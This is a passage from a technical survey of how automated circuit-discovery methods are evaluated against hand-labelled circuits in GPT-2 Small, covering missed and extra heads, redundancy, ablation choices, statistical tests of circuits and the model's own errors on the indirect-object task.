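2. Sort the important nodes into the two roles, according to how much each node changes the similarities between tokens.

A penalty on the number of important nodes keeps the circuit small.

For IOI, each method selected 50, 100, 150 or 200 nodes. Nodes with no connection to the input or output were discarded, and recovery was measured as the percentage of the labelled circuit that remained. S³martCirc and plain activation patching recovered about the same percentage, and more than the other methods. Edge Pruning (adapted to select nodes) and IBCircuit recovered much less, even with 200 nodes.

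This test is hard because every MLP neuron counts as a separate node. GPT-2 Small has 36,864 MLP neurons and 144 heads, so 200 nodes chosen at random would contain on average 0.14 of the 26 labelled heads. Recovering even a few heads is therefore well above chance. Zheng and colleagues write that 100% recovery isn't achievable with so many nodes to choose from, but even the smallest selection, 50 nodes, is large enough to include all 26 heads.

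However, the percentage doesn't account for false positives. A selection of 200 nodes contains at least 174 that aren't in the IOI circuit, and returning more nodes can raise a method's score but never lower it. Some of those 174 may be neurons that matter for IOI, since the researchers never looked for neurons, and the score doesn't distinguish them from mistakes.

### Which scores are comparable

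Only the results of Conmy and colleagues and of Syed and colleagues are clearly comparable, because both score edges against the same labels. Each later study changed the items it scored, the labels, or both. Recovering 60% in CircuitKIT means finding nine heads from a list of 15, while 60% in the S³martCirc comparison would mean finding about 16 heads among 37,000 nodes. Neither figure corresponds to a particular AUC.

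IBCircuit's results vary widely between papers. It had the best IOI curve in its own paper, found five heads out of 15 in CircuitKIT, and did poorly in the comparison by Zheng and colleagues. In their main experiment on GPT-2 Small, the nodes it selected didn't form a connected circuit. These results don't strictly contradict one another, because Bian and colleagues searched only among heads, while Zheng and colleagues also searched among neurons. A setting that works for 144 nodes may fail for 37,000.

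Zheng and colleagues also made each corrupted prompt by swapping the second name instead of using ABC prompts, so their activation patching result may not hold in the usual IOI set-up.

Rankings within one study are more reliable, since all the methods are at least scored against the same labels. But the 2023 table shows that changing the metric or ablation can reverse the order.

### Settings chosen with the labels in view

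The main 2023 results use KL divergence and resample ablation, and ACDC scores highest with this combination on both tasks. Conmy and colleagues call KL divergence "the least flawed of all metrics we tried". They chose and recommend it partly because it recovered several known circuits and partly because the other metrics had problems. The labels were therefore used both to design the method and to test it, so the reported AUCs are probably higher than a user should expect on a new task.

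Their other arguments against task metrics and zero ablation don't depend on labelled circuits. Still, someone who didn't know which of the four settings to use would have done better with HISP than with ACDC. Averaged over the settings, HISP's edge AUC is 0.81 on IOI and 0.70 on greater-than, compared with 0.61 and 0.63 for ACDC.

The docstring results offer a rough check. Suppose a researcher had picked each method's best setting on docstring alone and then applied it to the two GPT-2 tasks:

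| Method | Best setting on docstring | Edge AUC on docstring | Edge AUC on IOI | Edge AUC on greater-than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | KL divergence, resample ablation | 0.982 | 0.869 | 0.853 |
| SP | Task metric, resample ablation | 0.942 | 0.707 | 0.812 |
| HISP | Task metric, either ablation | 0.821 | 0.836 | 0.706 |

ACDC still comes first on both tasks, so its lead doesn't depend entirely on using the IOI and greater-than labels to choose the setting. But it does depend on choosing KL divergence over the task metric, and ACDC's docstring score was only 0.010 lower with the task metric, at 0.972. A researcher who chose the task metric would have got 0.589 on IOI and 0.461 on greater-than, the lowest scores of the three methods. The paper even favours the task metric for docstring in its text, contrary to its table.

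The same question arises for S³martCirc, a newer method in which a number α sets the balance between reproducing the model's output (α = 1) and predicting the right answer (α = 0). Zheng and colleagues used 0.75 for IOI in GPT-2 Small. Of the five values they tested, this one recovered the most labelled nodes, and removing the resulting circuit also reduced the model's accuracy the most. They may have chosen it for either or both of these reasons, but in any case the setting already suited the IOI labels before the comparison on those labels began.

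In their experiments, performance fell sharply with α at 1, which leaves KL divergence as the only measure of the circuit's output. Conmy and colleagues, by contrast, had found that ACDC matched the IOI labels best with KL divergence alone. The labels can help to tune a particular method, but they don't identify one metric that works best for every method.

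## Which labelled heads are missed and which unlabelled heads appear

All nine heads in the IOI circuit in Conmy and colleagues' main figure are labelled ones, but the circuit misses the other 17 of the 26 labelled heads. It came from a run that used KL divergence and a threshold of 0.0575. Conmy and colleagues report that these nine heads are enough to do the task.

In one passage of their appendix, they list these heads as Previous Token, S-Inhibition and Name Mover Heads, but in another they write that the circuit has no Previous Token Heads. The second passage is probably right. In the IOI team's account, Previous Token Heads affect the answer only through the Induction Heads, so a circuit with just the three classes in the first passage couldn't detect the repeated name. The first passage may give the wrong name for the class that detects it.

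The 443-edge circuit, found at a threshold of 0.00398, includes the Previous Token Heads and both Negative Name Movers, 10.7 and 11.10, but also many heads that the IOI team never described, such as 9.2 and 11.11. The two runs also differ in that only the larger one separated the heads' queries, keys and values. ACDC didn't find the Negative Name Movers at any threshold when the metric was logit difference.

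### Heads that work against the right answer

In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) patched each of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads on 1,000 pairs of IOI and ABC prompts. Replacing the output of head 10.7 with its value from the ABC prompt raised the logit difference by 1.25, and doing the same to 11.10 raised it by 0.83. When ACDC maximises logit difference, it counts both changes as improvements, so no threshold recovers these heads.

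*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) is a detailed study of head 10.7. If earlier parts of the model already favour a word that appears in the prompt, the head attends to that word and lowers its score. On an IOI prompt, that word is "Mary". Head 11.10 does the same.

The two heads also back each other up. Once 10.7 has lowered the score of "Mary", 11.10 has less to suppress, and ablating 10.7 often makes 11.10 suppress "Mary" more. McDougall and colleagues found that the path through 11.10 could explain up to half of 10.7's indirect effect (its effect through later components). This is probably why the 443-edge circuit connects the two heads. Without that connection, 11.10 would suppress "Mary" as much as if 10.7 had not lowered its score.

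Whether these heads hurt the right answer depends on which other heads are active. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues ablated S-Inhibition Head 8.6, the effects of 10.7 and 11.10 fell by half. When they ablated all three Name Movers, 10.7 began to help the right answer slightly, by 0.27. This fits copy suppression, since 10.7 has little to suppress when nothing is promoting "Mary".

Heads like these also appear in other models. In GPT-2 Medium, the two heads that most clearly suppress copying are among the three that push the output furthest from the right answer on IOI. McDougall and colleagues also found weaker examples in some models of the Pythia family. A method that discards negative heads will therefore probably miss real parts of the computation in other models too.

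### Heads that can stand in for each other

Redundancy causes a different kind of miss. Conmy and colleagues illustrate it with the formula

output = 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y),

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves others unchanged. If x and y can each be 0 or 1, this is an OR gate, which outputs 1 if at least one input is 1:

| x | y | 1 − x − y | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
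| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose two heads supply x and y, the output is x OR y, both inputs are 1, and ablation sets an input to 0. If ACDC tests x first, the output stays at 1, so ACDC deletes that edge. Ablating y then changes the output to 0, so ACDC keeps the edge from y. If it had tested y first, it would have kept x instead. Either circuit reproduces the output on this prompt, but if the hand-labelled circuit includes both heads, the one ACDC removed counts as a miss.

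Gradient methods do worse because they give both inputs a score of zero. With both inputs at 1, the ReLU receives −1, where its slope is zero. When Conmy and colleagues built a one-layer transformer with this OR gate, ACDC found one input and HISP found neither. Subnetwork probing found one input and several irrelevant nodes. Conmy and colleagues also note that EAP is no better at finding OR gates.

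EAP-IG, which averages the gradient over several steps between the two prompts, should find both inputs. If x and y rise together from 0 to 1 in five steps, the slope is 1 at 0.2 and 0.4 and zero at 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. Each input then gets a score of magnitude 0.4, so the method would keep both or neither.

The Backup Name Movers are the best-known case of redundancy in IOI. In its default order, ACDC tests the output edges of six of the eight backup heads before those of any Name Mover, so the Name Movers are still active at that point.

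Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested which of the eight labelled Backup Name Movers behave as backups by measuring each head's effect before and after ablating the three Name Movers. Head 10.2 does, as its contribution to the logit difference rose from 0.05 to 0.31. Heads 10.6 and 11.9 had smaller gains, of 0.10 and 0.07. Head 11.2 went from lowering the logit difference by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24. Because it lowers the logit difference in the intact model, as the Negative Name Movers do, a search based on that metric would discard it there.

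But heads 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10 had almost the same effect whether or not the Name Movers were working. All three are among the four heads that the IOI team described as most like Name Movers. The two teams measured different things, because the IOI team used averages instead of values from single prompts and looked at each head's direct effect on the output. Still, heads 10.1 and 10.10 seem to be minor Name Movers that always contribute about 0.11 each. If a method misses them, it is probably because their effects are small.

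The early MLPs in the greater-than circuit are also partly redundant. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured the difference between the average logit for years above the start year and the average for the other years. Ablating MLP 1 alone lowered this difference by 0.37 and ablating MLP 2 alone lowered it by 0.52, but ablating both lowered it by 1.11, more than the sum of the separate effects (0.89). Each MLP partly compensates for the loss of the other, so ablating them one at a time underestimates the importance of both.

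When several routes do the same job, small details can affect which one a search keeps. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues ran ACDC on five Pythia models with a sequence-copying task, where the model should predict "D" after "A B C D … A B C". They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data and did three runs for each condition. The 75 circuits differed, even between runs with equally common tokens. But in all except the smallest model, the edges shared by most conditions were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. If IOI in GPT-2 Small works similarly, ACDC misses some labelled heads because it keeps an alternative route, though Bayat Makou and colleagues didn't test that model or task.

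### EAP's scores for each class

Syed and colleagues grouped the labelled IOI edges by the class of head they start from and looked at each group's EAP scores. Edges from the Name Movers mostly had large negative scores, because patching them lowers the logit difference. Edges from the Negative Name Movers mostly had positive scores. EAP ignores the sign, so it can keep both classes.

The scores for edges from the Previous Token, Duplicate Token, Induction and S-Inhibition Heads centre on zero, but these heads can still matter. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues patched whole heads, the four with the largest positive effects were three S-Inhibition Heads and Induction Head 5.5, each contributing about 1 or more to the logit difference.

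This is probably partly because a Name Mover acts mainly through its edge to the output, whereas an S-Inhibition Head acts through many edges. An S-Inhibition Head also raises the logit difference by helping the Name Movers find "Mary", and lowers it by helping the Negative Name Movers find that name. The effects of a class's edges could therefore be large in both directions and still centre on zero. The labels also connect every head to the MLPs, and many of those edges may do nothing.

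EAP's gradients could also be inaccurate for these heads. Patching the labelled S-Inhibition edges one at a time and comparing the true effects with EAP's scores would test this. It would take little compute, because only 52 of these edges run between heads.

### Interaction effects and the Induction Heads

Patching can run in either direction, and for many IOI heads the direction changes the answer. Let Y(p, h) be the logit difference when the model runs on prompt p but one head's output comes from prompt h. Vaidvanathan and colleagues compare two effects:

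- **Noising** puts the head's ABC output into the IOI run. The effect is Y(IOI, IOI) − Y(IOI, ABC).
- **Denoising** puts the head's IOI output into the ABC run. The effect is Y(ABC, IOI) − Y(ABC, ABC).

The interaction effect is the noising effect minus the denoising effect. It measures how much the head's contribution depends on what the rest of the model is doing. It would be zero if the rest of the model were linear.

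In the OR gate, with x as the head and y as the rest of the model, noising has an effect of 1 − 1 = 0 and denoising has an effect of 1 − 0 = 1, so the interaction is −1. In an AND gate, where both inputs must be 1, noising has an effect of 1 and denoising has an effect of 0, so the interaction is +1. The IOI circuit has heads of both kinds. Name Mover 9.9 has a denoising effect of 2.58 but a noising effect of only 0.29, because other heads make up for most of its loss. Induction Head 5.5 has a denoising effect of 0.02 and a noising effect of 1.08, because it depends on other heads to have any effect.

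Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked all 144 heads by each effect, from most positive to most negative. The numbers of labelled heads in the top 26 are:

| Class | Labelled heads | Top 26 by noising | Top 26 by denoising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Duplicate Token | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Induction | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| S-Inhibition | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Name Mover | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Negative Name Mover | 2 | 0 | 0 |
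| Backup Name Mover | 8 | 4 | 7 |
| Total | 26 | 19 | 14 |

Noising misses one Name Mover, head 9.6, which ranks 142nd. Replacing its output raises the logit difference by 0.47, so a search for heads that help the right answer would exclude it. Sorting heads by the absolute size of their effects would recover 9.6, both Negative Name Movers and backup head 11.2, since these four have the most negative effects.

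Denoising leaves out the interaction, and three of the four Induction Heads drop out of the top 26. Head 5.9 falls from 9th to 32nd, 6.9 from 8th to 52nd and 5.8 from 22nd to 59th. Head 5.5 stays in but falls from 2nd to 19th.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues explain that the ABC prompt has no repeated name, so the heads that detect repetition have nothing to detect. The metric probably contributes too, because it compares "Mary" with "John", and neither name appears in a sentence about Alice, Bob and Charlie. Even if a restored Induction Head directs the Name Movers correctly, they have no "Mary" to copy.

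Noising also misses all four Induction Heads when the corrupted prompt swaps the two names instead of replacing them with three new ones. If "John" and "Mary" trade places throughout, the corrupted prompt still repeats a name, and the earlier copy is in the same position. The Induction Heads pass on that position, so their output should be much the same on both prompts, and patching it should change little. A method that misses the Induction Heads on such prompts may therefore be measuring correctly. A fair test of whether it finds the labelled heads requires prompts like the ABC ones.

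Compiled transformers are poorly suited to testing for misses of this kind, because 99 of the 129 compiled programs that Vaidvanathan and colleagues checked had no measurable interaction effects. A method can therefore recover compiled circuits perfectly and still have trouble with the redundancy and dependence between heads in GPT-2 Small.

### Unlabelled heads as errors or as gaps in the labels

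The docstring task shows that hand labelling can miss a head that belongs in the circuit. The hand-made circuit had eight heads. With KL divergence and a threshold of 0.095, ACDC returned five of them plus the unlabelled head 1.0. The researchers who had found the circuit by hand later added this head because it improved the circuit's performance. ACDC also showed how head 1.0 connects to the other heads, which nobody had worked out before.

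Of the three labelled heads that ACDC missed, 0.2 and 0.4 did not matter on these prompts. Conmy and colleagues, who say the human authors added both manually, left them out of their own reference labels. The third, 1.2, plays a supporting role, and ACDC found it at a lower threshold. So three of the four disagreements about heads were problems with the labels, and one was a miss by ACDC.

By maximising logit difference, ACDC found a circuit that is smaller than the hand-labelled one and closer to the full model in both KL divergence and logit difference. The hand-labelled circuit, which consists of the eight labelled heads with all their connections, has 464 edges, a KL divergence of 0.83 from the full model and a logit difference of −0.62. The ACDC circuit has 98 edges, a KL divergence of 0.67 and a logit difference of 0.32. The full model's logit difference is 0.48.

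Conmy and colleagues call the additional heads in the 443-edge IOI circuit "extraneous", but they don't report what heads 9.2 or 11.11 do. At least four explanations are possible, and an experiment could test each one.

1. The head may affect the output without affecting the choice between the two names. If patching 9.2 changes the KL divergence but not the logit difference, ACDC was right to keep it, and the IOI team was also right to leave it out, because they were explaining something narrower.
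2. The head may matter only for the sentence about the bottle of milk, the one template that Conmy and colleagues used. Patching it on all 15 of the original templates would show this.
3. ACDC may have kept the head because of the order in which it tested the edges. Running it again with other orders and other samples of prompts would show whether the head keeps coming back. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend something similar, which is to keep only the edges that most runs select.
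4. The IOI team may have missed it. In that case, adding the head to the 26 should bring the circuit's behaviour closer to the full model's, both with everything in place and after removing the same heads from each. It should also be possible to say what the head attends to and which later heads use its output.

Two results give good reason to take the fourth explanation seriously. In the noising ranking, the top 12 heads are all labelled, but seven of the next 14 are not. Vaidvanathan and colleagues also ablated all 118 unlabelled heads together, and the logit difference fell by 1.44, so some of those heads must help with the task, though the effect may be spread thinly over many.

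Variengien reached a similar view after a stricter version of his own test, in which he kept only the direct connections between heads inside the circuit but left many of the circuit's inputs intact. The logit difference fell to 22% of the model's and varied greatly between prompts. He still thought the published circuit was one of the best small sets of paths for explaining the behaviour, but concluded that many more paths matter and are hard to describe briefly. The missing paths don't have to involve unlabelled heads, because his test also cut the routes through MLPs inside the circuit.

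Testing an unlabelled head only in the intact model could give the wrong answer. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues ablated the 118 unlabelled heads after the 26 labelled ones, the logit difference rose by 1.08 instead of falling. These heads help the model when the circuit is working but push it towards the wrong name once the labelled heads are ablated. Anyone testing 9.2 or 11.11 should therefore measure its effect both with the labelled heads in place and with groups of them ablated, as the IOI team did to find the backup heads.

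## Whether the labelled circuits reproduce the model

Researchers can test a labelled circuit in the same way as one that an algorithm returns, by running it alone and comparing its output with the full model's. Conmy and colleagues did this with the two edge sets they used for scoring:

| Labelled edges | Measure | Full model | Circuit alone | Share | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI (1,041) | Logit difference | 4.11 | 3.24 | 79% | 0.44 |
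| Greater-than (262) | Probability difference | 84% | 72% | 86% | 0.078 |

For IOI, the labelled edges give a logit difference of 3.24, or odds of about 26 to 1 in favour of the right name, compared with 61 to 1 for the full model. The KL divergence of 0.44 is less reassuring, since it is more than twice the 0.19 in the earlier made-up example, where an ablation cut the probability of "Mary" from a half to a quarter. The labelled edges therefore preserve the choice between the two names better than they preserve the rest of the prediction, which makes sense because the IOI team only tried to explain that choice.

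The greater-than edges reproduce the model more closely on both measures. Hanna and colleagues' extended circuit reached 88% of the model's score, so Conmy and colleagues lost little by leaving out most connections into the heads' queries.

### The 87% under other measurements

The IOI team's own figure of 87% came from a test that ablated whole heads outside the circuit, replaced them with averages, and kept each labelled head only at its labelled token position. Miller and colleagues repeated this test and changed those choices:

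- Ablating edges instead of whole heads raised the score substantially.
- Using values from single ABC prompts instead of averages lowered it. The difference was statistically significant for heads (p = 0.00001) but not for edges.
- Ignoring token positions, so that the labelled parts stay intact at every token, consistently lowered it.

Some combinations gave scores above 100% or below 0%. The version with edges and token positions is closest to the IOI paper's claim, because the paper's diagram specifies both. Its median score was well over 100%, so on a typical sentence the circuit favoured the right name by a wider margin than the full model did.

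Ablating only whole heads keeps every connection between labelled heads, including those the diagram doesn't show. Ignoring positions also keeps more of the model. In both comparisons, the version that kept less of the model scored higher, so some of the omitted connections probably work against the right answer, as the Negative Name Movers do. A score of 150%, like a score of 50%, can therefore mean that the circuit is missing parts.

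The circuit scored higher on sentences that mention the repeated name first, such as "When John and Mary … John", than on those that start with the indirect object. The score also rose steadily with the number of ABC prompts used to compute the averages. The IOI team had used only about seven per template.

The order of the arithmetic also makes a difference. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all sentences and then divided the circuit's average by the model's. One could instead compute a percentage for each sentence and average the percentages. With two made-up sentences:

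- Sentence 1: the model's logit difference is 4.0 and the circuit's is 3.0, or 75%.
- Sentence 2: the model's is 0.5 and the circuit's is 1.0, or 200%.

Averaging before dividing gives 2.0 / 2.25, or 89%, while averaging the percentages gives 137.5%. Miller and colleagues also got much higher scores on the real IOI sentences when they averaged the percentages.

The second method is very sensitive to sentences on which the model barely prefers either name. If the model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, the circuit scores 20,000%. This is presumably why a few sentences in the experiment scored tens of thousands of percent. Wang and colleagues' method is more stable, but it doesn't show how much the sentences differ. The middle half of the per-sentence scores spans up to 50 percentage points, which a few extreme values can't explain. The circuit therefore differs from the model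 on many individual sentences, even though it matches on average.

### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research published a stricter test, causal scrubbing, in 2022. It tests claims about what each part of the circuit does, as well as which parts belong to it. Researchers state what information each node carries, then replace the node's activation with one from another prompt where that information is the same. If the explanation is right, the output should stay the same.

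The IOI team's experiments with reversed names suggest that later heads use some information about which name is repeated, as well as its position. A claim that Duplicate Token Head 3.0 passes on only the position of the first "John" would therefore probably fail. If the claim were true, the head's output could be replaced with its output from a sentence about Alice without affecting later heads, as long as the first "Alice" was in the same position.

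The full version of the test also follows every path through the model separately. At each layer, a path can skip the attention heads or pass through one of the 12, then skip or pass through the MLP. That makes 26 choices per layer and 26¹² (about 95 quadrillion) paths through GPT-2 Small's 12 layers. Miller and colleagues left this kind of test out of their experiments because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

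Variengien ran strict tests of the IOI circuit using a simpler form of causal scrubbing. The circuit recovered about half of the logit difference in the first test and only 22% in the second, which kept just the direct connections between heads.

Variengien's 22% seems to contradict the edge test's median of over 100%, since both tests confine information to the claimed connections. The MLPs are the most likely reason for the difference. The auto_circuit library keeps MLPs that lie between two connected groups of heads, while Variengien's stricter test cut the routes through them. If this explains the difference, the IOI circuit depends heavily on MLPs whose role nobody has described.

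### Five statistical tests

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned the usual claims about circuits into statistical tests. They used Conmy and colleagues' experimental set-up to examine the circuits that others had used as ground truth. Three of the five tests check for the properties of an ideal circuit, and the other two compare the circuit with random ones.

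| Test | What the circuit must do to pass | IOI | Greater-than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Score higher than the full model on 40% to 60% of prompts | Fails (24%) | Fails (7%) |
| Independence | Leave the rest of the model with scores that are unrelated to the full model's | Fails | Fails |
| Minimality | Contain no edge that matters as little as an irrelevant one | Fails | Fails |
| Sufficiency | Match the model better than 90% of random circuits do | Passes | Passes |
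| Partial necessity | Do more damage when removed than 90% of random circuits do | Passes | Passes |

The circuits in both compiled transformers passed all three ideal tests, so a circuit can pass them. But those circuits reproduce their models exactly, and a trained model may not contain any small circuit that does.

The equivalence test checks whether the circuit and the model each score higher on about half of the prompts, as they should if they are equally good. It measures how often the circuit scores below the model, but not by how much. A circuit that was always 0.001 below the model would fail, and one that was far above it on half of the prompts and far below it on the rest would pass. The greater-than circuit scores higher than the model on only 7% of prompts. The IOI circuit does so on about a quarter, which fits the wide spread that Miller and colleagues found.

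For the independence test, Shi and colleagues ablated the circuit and checked whether the remaining model's scores still varied with the full model's. The scores did for both IOI (p = 0.01) and greater-than (p < 0.001). They concluded that some of the information the model uses for the task remains outside the circuit.

However, the two sets of scores could be related for another reason. In the greater-than task, a start year of 10 leaves 89 right answers and a start year of 90 leaves nine, so almost any version of the model will score better on the first. For IOI, the model may assign some first names a higher probability than others, with or without the circuit. A fairer test would compare only prompts with the same start year or the same pair of names.

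In the minimality test, the researchers added a random path to the circuit, removed one of the new edges and recorded how much the score changed. They repeated this 10,000 times to estimate how much removing an irrelevant edge typically changes the score. They then removed each labelled edge in turn and compared the change with these results. The whole circuit fails if even one edge matters no more than the irrelevant ones, so the test is hard to pass with 1,041 edges, even after correcting for the number of edges tested.

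The next experiment shows more clearly how many edges are unnecessary. The researchers removed increasing numbers of edges from each circuit, starting with the least important. They could remove about 50% of the greater-than edges and 20% of the IOI edges without making the circuit less faithful. If these were the edge sets used for scoring, they could remove about 130 greater-than edges and 210 IOI edges.

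The IOI result is surprising if most of the 780 edges that involve an MLP are unimportant, as comments in auto_circuit suggest. More of these edges may matter than the comments suggest, many may matter only as a group, or removing edges in a different order might eliminate more of them. For IOI, removing further edges sometimes made the circuit more faithful again, probably because some of those edges push the output away from the right answer.

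### Comparison with random circuits

The sufficiency test gave the most favourable results. Both labelled circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges, although the IOI circuit has only 3% of the model's edges and the greater-than circuit has less than 1%.

This result is less impressive than it sounds. If a random circuit includes each edge with 90% probability, the chance that it contains all 262 greater-than edges is about one in a trillion. For the 1,041 IOI edges, it is less than one in 10⁴⁷. A random circuit of this size will almost certainly lack something important, and a larger labelled circuit is easier to break in this way. Shi and colleagues drew random paths instead of single edges, so the exact odds were different, but the same problem applies. The result still shows that the labelled circuits are better than chance.

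In the test of partial necessity, removing the labelled circuit did more damage than removing random circuits of the same size, whether these came from the whole model or only from edges outside the labelled circuit. Removing the labelled circuit also did more damage than removing the whole model, but only when the researchers ablated with values from corrupted prompts rather than with zeros.

For IOI, the unlabelled heads probably explain this. If every activation comes from an ABC prompt, nothing in the activations favours "Mary" over "John", so the logit difference should be close to zero. If only the circuit is ablated, the remaining heads still process the original sentence, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that these heads push the model towards the wrong name. The logit difference can then fall below zero, which counts as more damage than a difference of zero. A large drop after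 removing a circuit is therefore poor evidence that the circuit is complete.

### Sentences that repeat both names

The IOI circuit works by detecting which name occurs twice, so it should do worse on a sentence that repeats both names. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tested this with two kinds of altered prompts. In DoubleIO prompts, the indirect object also appears twice, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary was tired, so John gave a drink to". In TripleIO prompts, it appears three times.

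On ordinary IOI prompts, the circuit's logit difference was 0.895 times the model's. This ratio rose as the prompts became more misleading, to 1.285 on DoubleIO prompts and 2.586 on TripleIO prompts.

The paper attributes this to the ablation and calls it "S2 Hacking". The circuit keeps the Duplicate Token Heads only at S2, the second "John", and replaces their outputs elsewhere with averages, so they can't detect the repetition when "Mary" appears again. The circuit detects only the repeated "John" and easily predicts "Mary". In effect, the researchers chose which repetition the circuit detects, while the full model has to handle both.

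This complicates one of the IOI team's own results. Wang and colleagues correctly predicted from their description of the circuit that mentioning Mary again would mislead the model. But the circuit as they tested it, with its heads confined to their labelled positions, would probably not have been misled.

The same experiments are also good evidence for the circuit. To reproduce the model on DoubleIO prompts, the researchers only had to restore ten edges, which form the paths from the second "Mary" to the heads that detect repetition. TripleIO prompts needed another ten for the third "Mary". In both cases, the circuit came closest to the model when it included the paths from exactly the tokens that repeat a name. It reused all the original heads and needed no others.

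The base circuit shares 92% of its edges with the DoubleIO circuit and 85% with the TripleIO circuit, which is consistent with adding 10 or 20 edges to a circuit of about 115. The list of heads therefore generalises well to sentences that the IOI team never used to find it. The labelled positions do not generalise well, but this matters less for scoring automated methods because Conmy and colleagues' edge labels cover all positions.

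### The model's own mistakes

GPT-2 Small sometimes chooses the wrong name on ordinary IOI sentences too, and a complete explanation should account for that. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, generated 100,000 test prompts from 15 IOI templates and compared only the scores of the two names. The model preferred the wrong one on 884 prompts. They then ran several circuits on all 884 errors and a sample of 10,000 correct answers, and counted how often each circuit chose the same name as the model:

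| Circuit | Ablation | Faithfulness | Agreement where the model is right | Agreement where the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 labelled heads | Mean | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| 26 labelled heads | Resample | 0.644 | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| 26 labelled heads | Learned constants | 0.906 | 100% | 10.0% |
| ACDC, 402 edges | Mean | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| Edge Pruning, 256 to 268 edges | Mean | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |
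| EAP-IG, 6,498 edges | Mean | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |

Faithfulness here is the logit difference, rescaled so that 0 is the model with everything ablated and 1 is the full model. The labelled circuit scores 0.956, higher than the original 87%, perhaps partly because the researchers averaged over 128 ABC prompts per template instead of about seven. The learned constants are fixed values that they trained to keep the circuit's output as close as possible to the model's.

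With mean ablation, the labelled circuit recovers almost all of the average logit difference but gives the right answer on 85% of the sentences that the model gets wrong. The automated methods have the same problem, even though all three were meant to match the model's full output distribution, including its mistakes. EAP-IG does best, but its circuit contains a fifth of the model's edges.

Agreement on errors rises to 40.6% with resample ablation, but much of the increase could come from noisier choices. Tossing a coin would reproduce 50% of the errors, and with this ablation the circuit also gets about 9% of the model's correct answers wrong.

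The labelled circuit tends to favour the right name on sentences where the model chooses the wrong one. Zhang and colleagues paired 805 of the model's errors with correct answers that had nearly the same gap between the two names. With mean ablation, the circuit agreed with the model on 94.9% of these correct answers and 14.8% of the errors. If the errors were hard to reproduce only because they were close calls, which small random disturbances could tip either way, the circuit would have disagreed with the model about equally often on both groups. It must therefore lack something that pulls the model away from the right name on those sentences.

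### Sixty-three additions

The researchers searched for missing heads to add to the circuit. They considered all 144 heads at 25 kinds of token position, which gave 3,574 possible additions. They used gradients to pick promising candidates, then tested these exactly on more than 42,000 training prompts. The search rewarded additions that reproduced the model's errors and penalised large extensions and any loss of more than half a percentage point on correct answers.

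The final extension adds 63 combinations of a head and a position. On 26,000 new prompts, including 225 errors, it had these effects:

| | Labelled circuit | With the 63 additions |
|---|---|---|
| Errors reproduced, out of 225 | 32 (14.2%) | 169 (75.1%) |
| Agreement on correct answers | 99.34% | 98.93% |

The 75.1% is based on only 225 errors, so it has a margin of about six percentage points either way, which is small compared with the gain. Random extensions with the same structure reproduced between 17% and 41% of the errors, with a median of 29%. Some of the improvement therefore comes from having more of the model running, but most depends on which parts are added. A simple shift in favour of the repeated name, sized to lose the same number of correct answers, reproduced only 20% of the errors.

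The researchers traced the 137 newly reproduced errors and found two main causes. The first is the object in the sentence. In "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", the word "bone" affects what the S-Inhibition Heads read at the second "Courtney", which makes the Name Movers attend more to the wrong name. When the researchers put only this altered S-Inhibition signal into the original circuit, it made the same mistake as the model on 120 of the 137 prompts. Replacing the object's information with that of "snack" corrected 107 of them.

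Nobody knows yet which property of the object matters. It could help explain why the model's logit difference varied so much between sentences, which the IOI team could not explain well.

The second cause is that first-layer heads 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.10 alter the representation of the correct name, which makes the Name Movers less likely to retrieve it and the Negative Name Movers more likely. This was enough to reproduce 35 of the 137 errors. Two of these heads, 0.1 and 0.10, are already in the circuit as Duplicate Token Heads, but only at the second "John". The circuit therefore omits a position where these two heads act, and the labels used for scoring wouldn't show this because they don't include positions.

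### How much the errors matter

The model makes errors on less than 1% of IOI prompts, so the labelled circuit's failure to reproduce most of those errors has little effect on overall agreement. Across all 100,000 prompts, the circuit would choose the same name as the model about 98.8% of the time.

A program that always gave the right answer would agree with GPT-2 Small 99.1% of the time, even if it worked nothing like the model. Overall agreement is therefore almost no evidence of whether a circuit works like the model. The model's errors are more informative, because on those prompts a circuit that gives the right answer disagrees with the model. They also account for about 750 of the roughly 1,250 prompts on which the circuit and the model disagree.

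The rarity of the model's errors matters more when judging the extension. The extension reproduces 137 more of these errors but 106 fewer correct answers, so it agrees with the model on only 31 more of the 26,000 prompts, or 0.1 percentage points. On a further 5,200 prompts, the loss on correct answers was 0.85 percentage points, more than the researchers had allowed for in the search. The extension is useful for showing what the circuit lacks, but someone who cares about typical IOI sentences has little reason to replace 26 labelled nodes with 89.

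Zhang and colleagues left out greater-than because Hanna and colleagues had reported that the model's top answer is always correct, which leaves no errors for the circuit to reproduce. One could still run the same test on sentences where the model fails, such as those that give the year a war ended and ask for the year it started. The labelled circuit might do well on this test, because the model uses it for those sentences too.

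### Missing parts, surplus parts and artefacts

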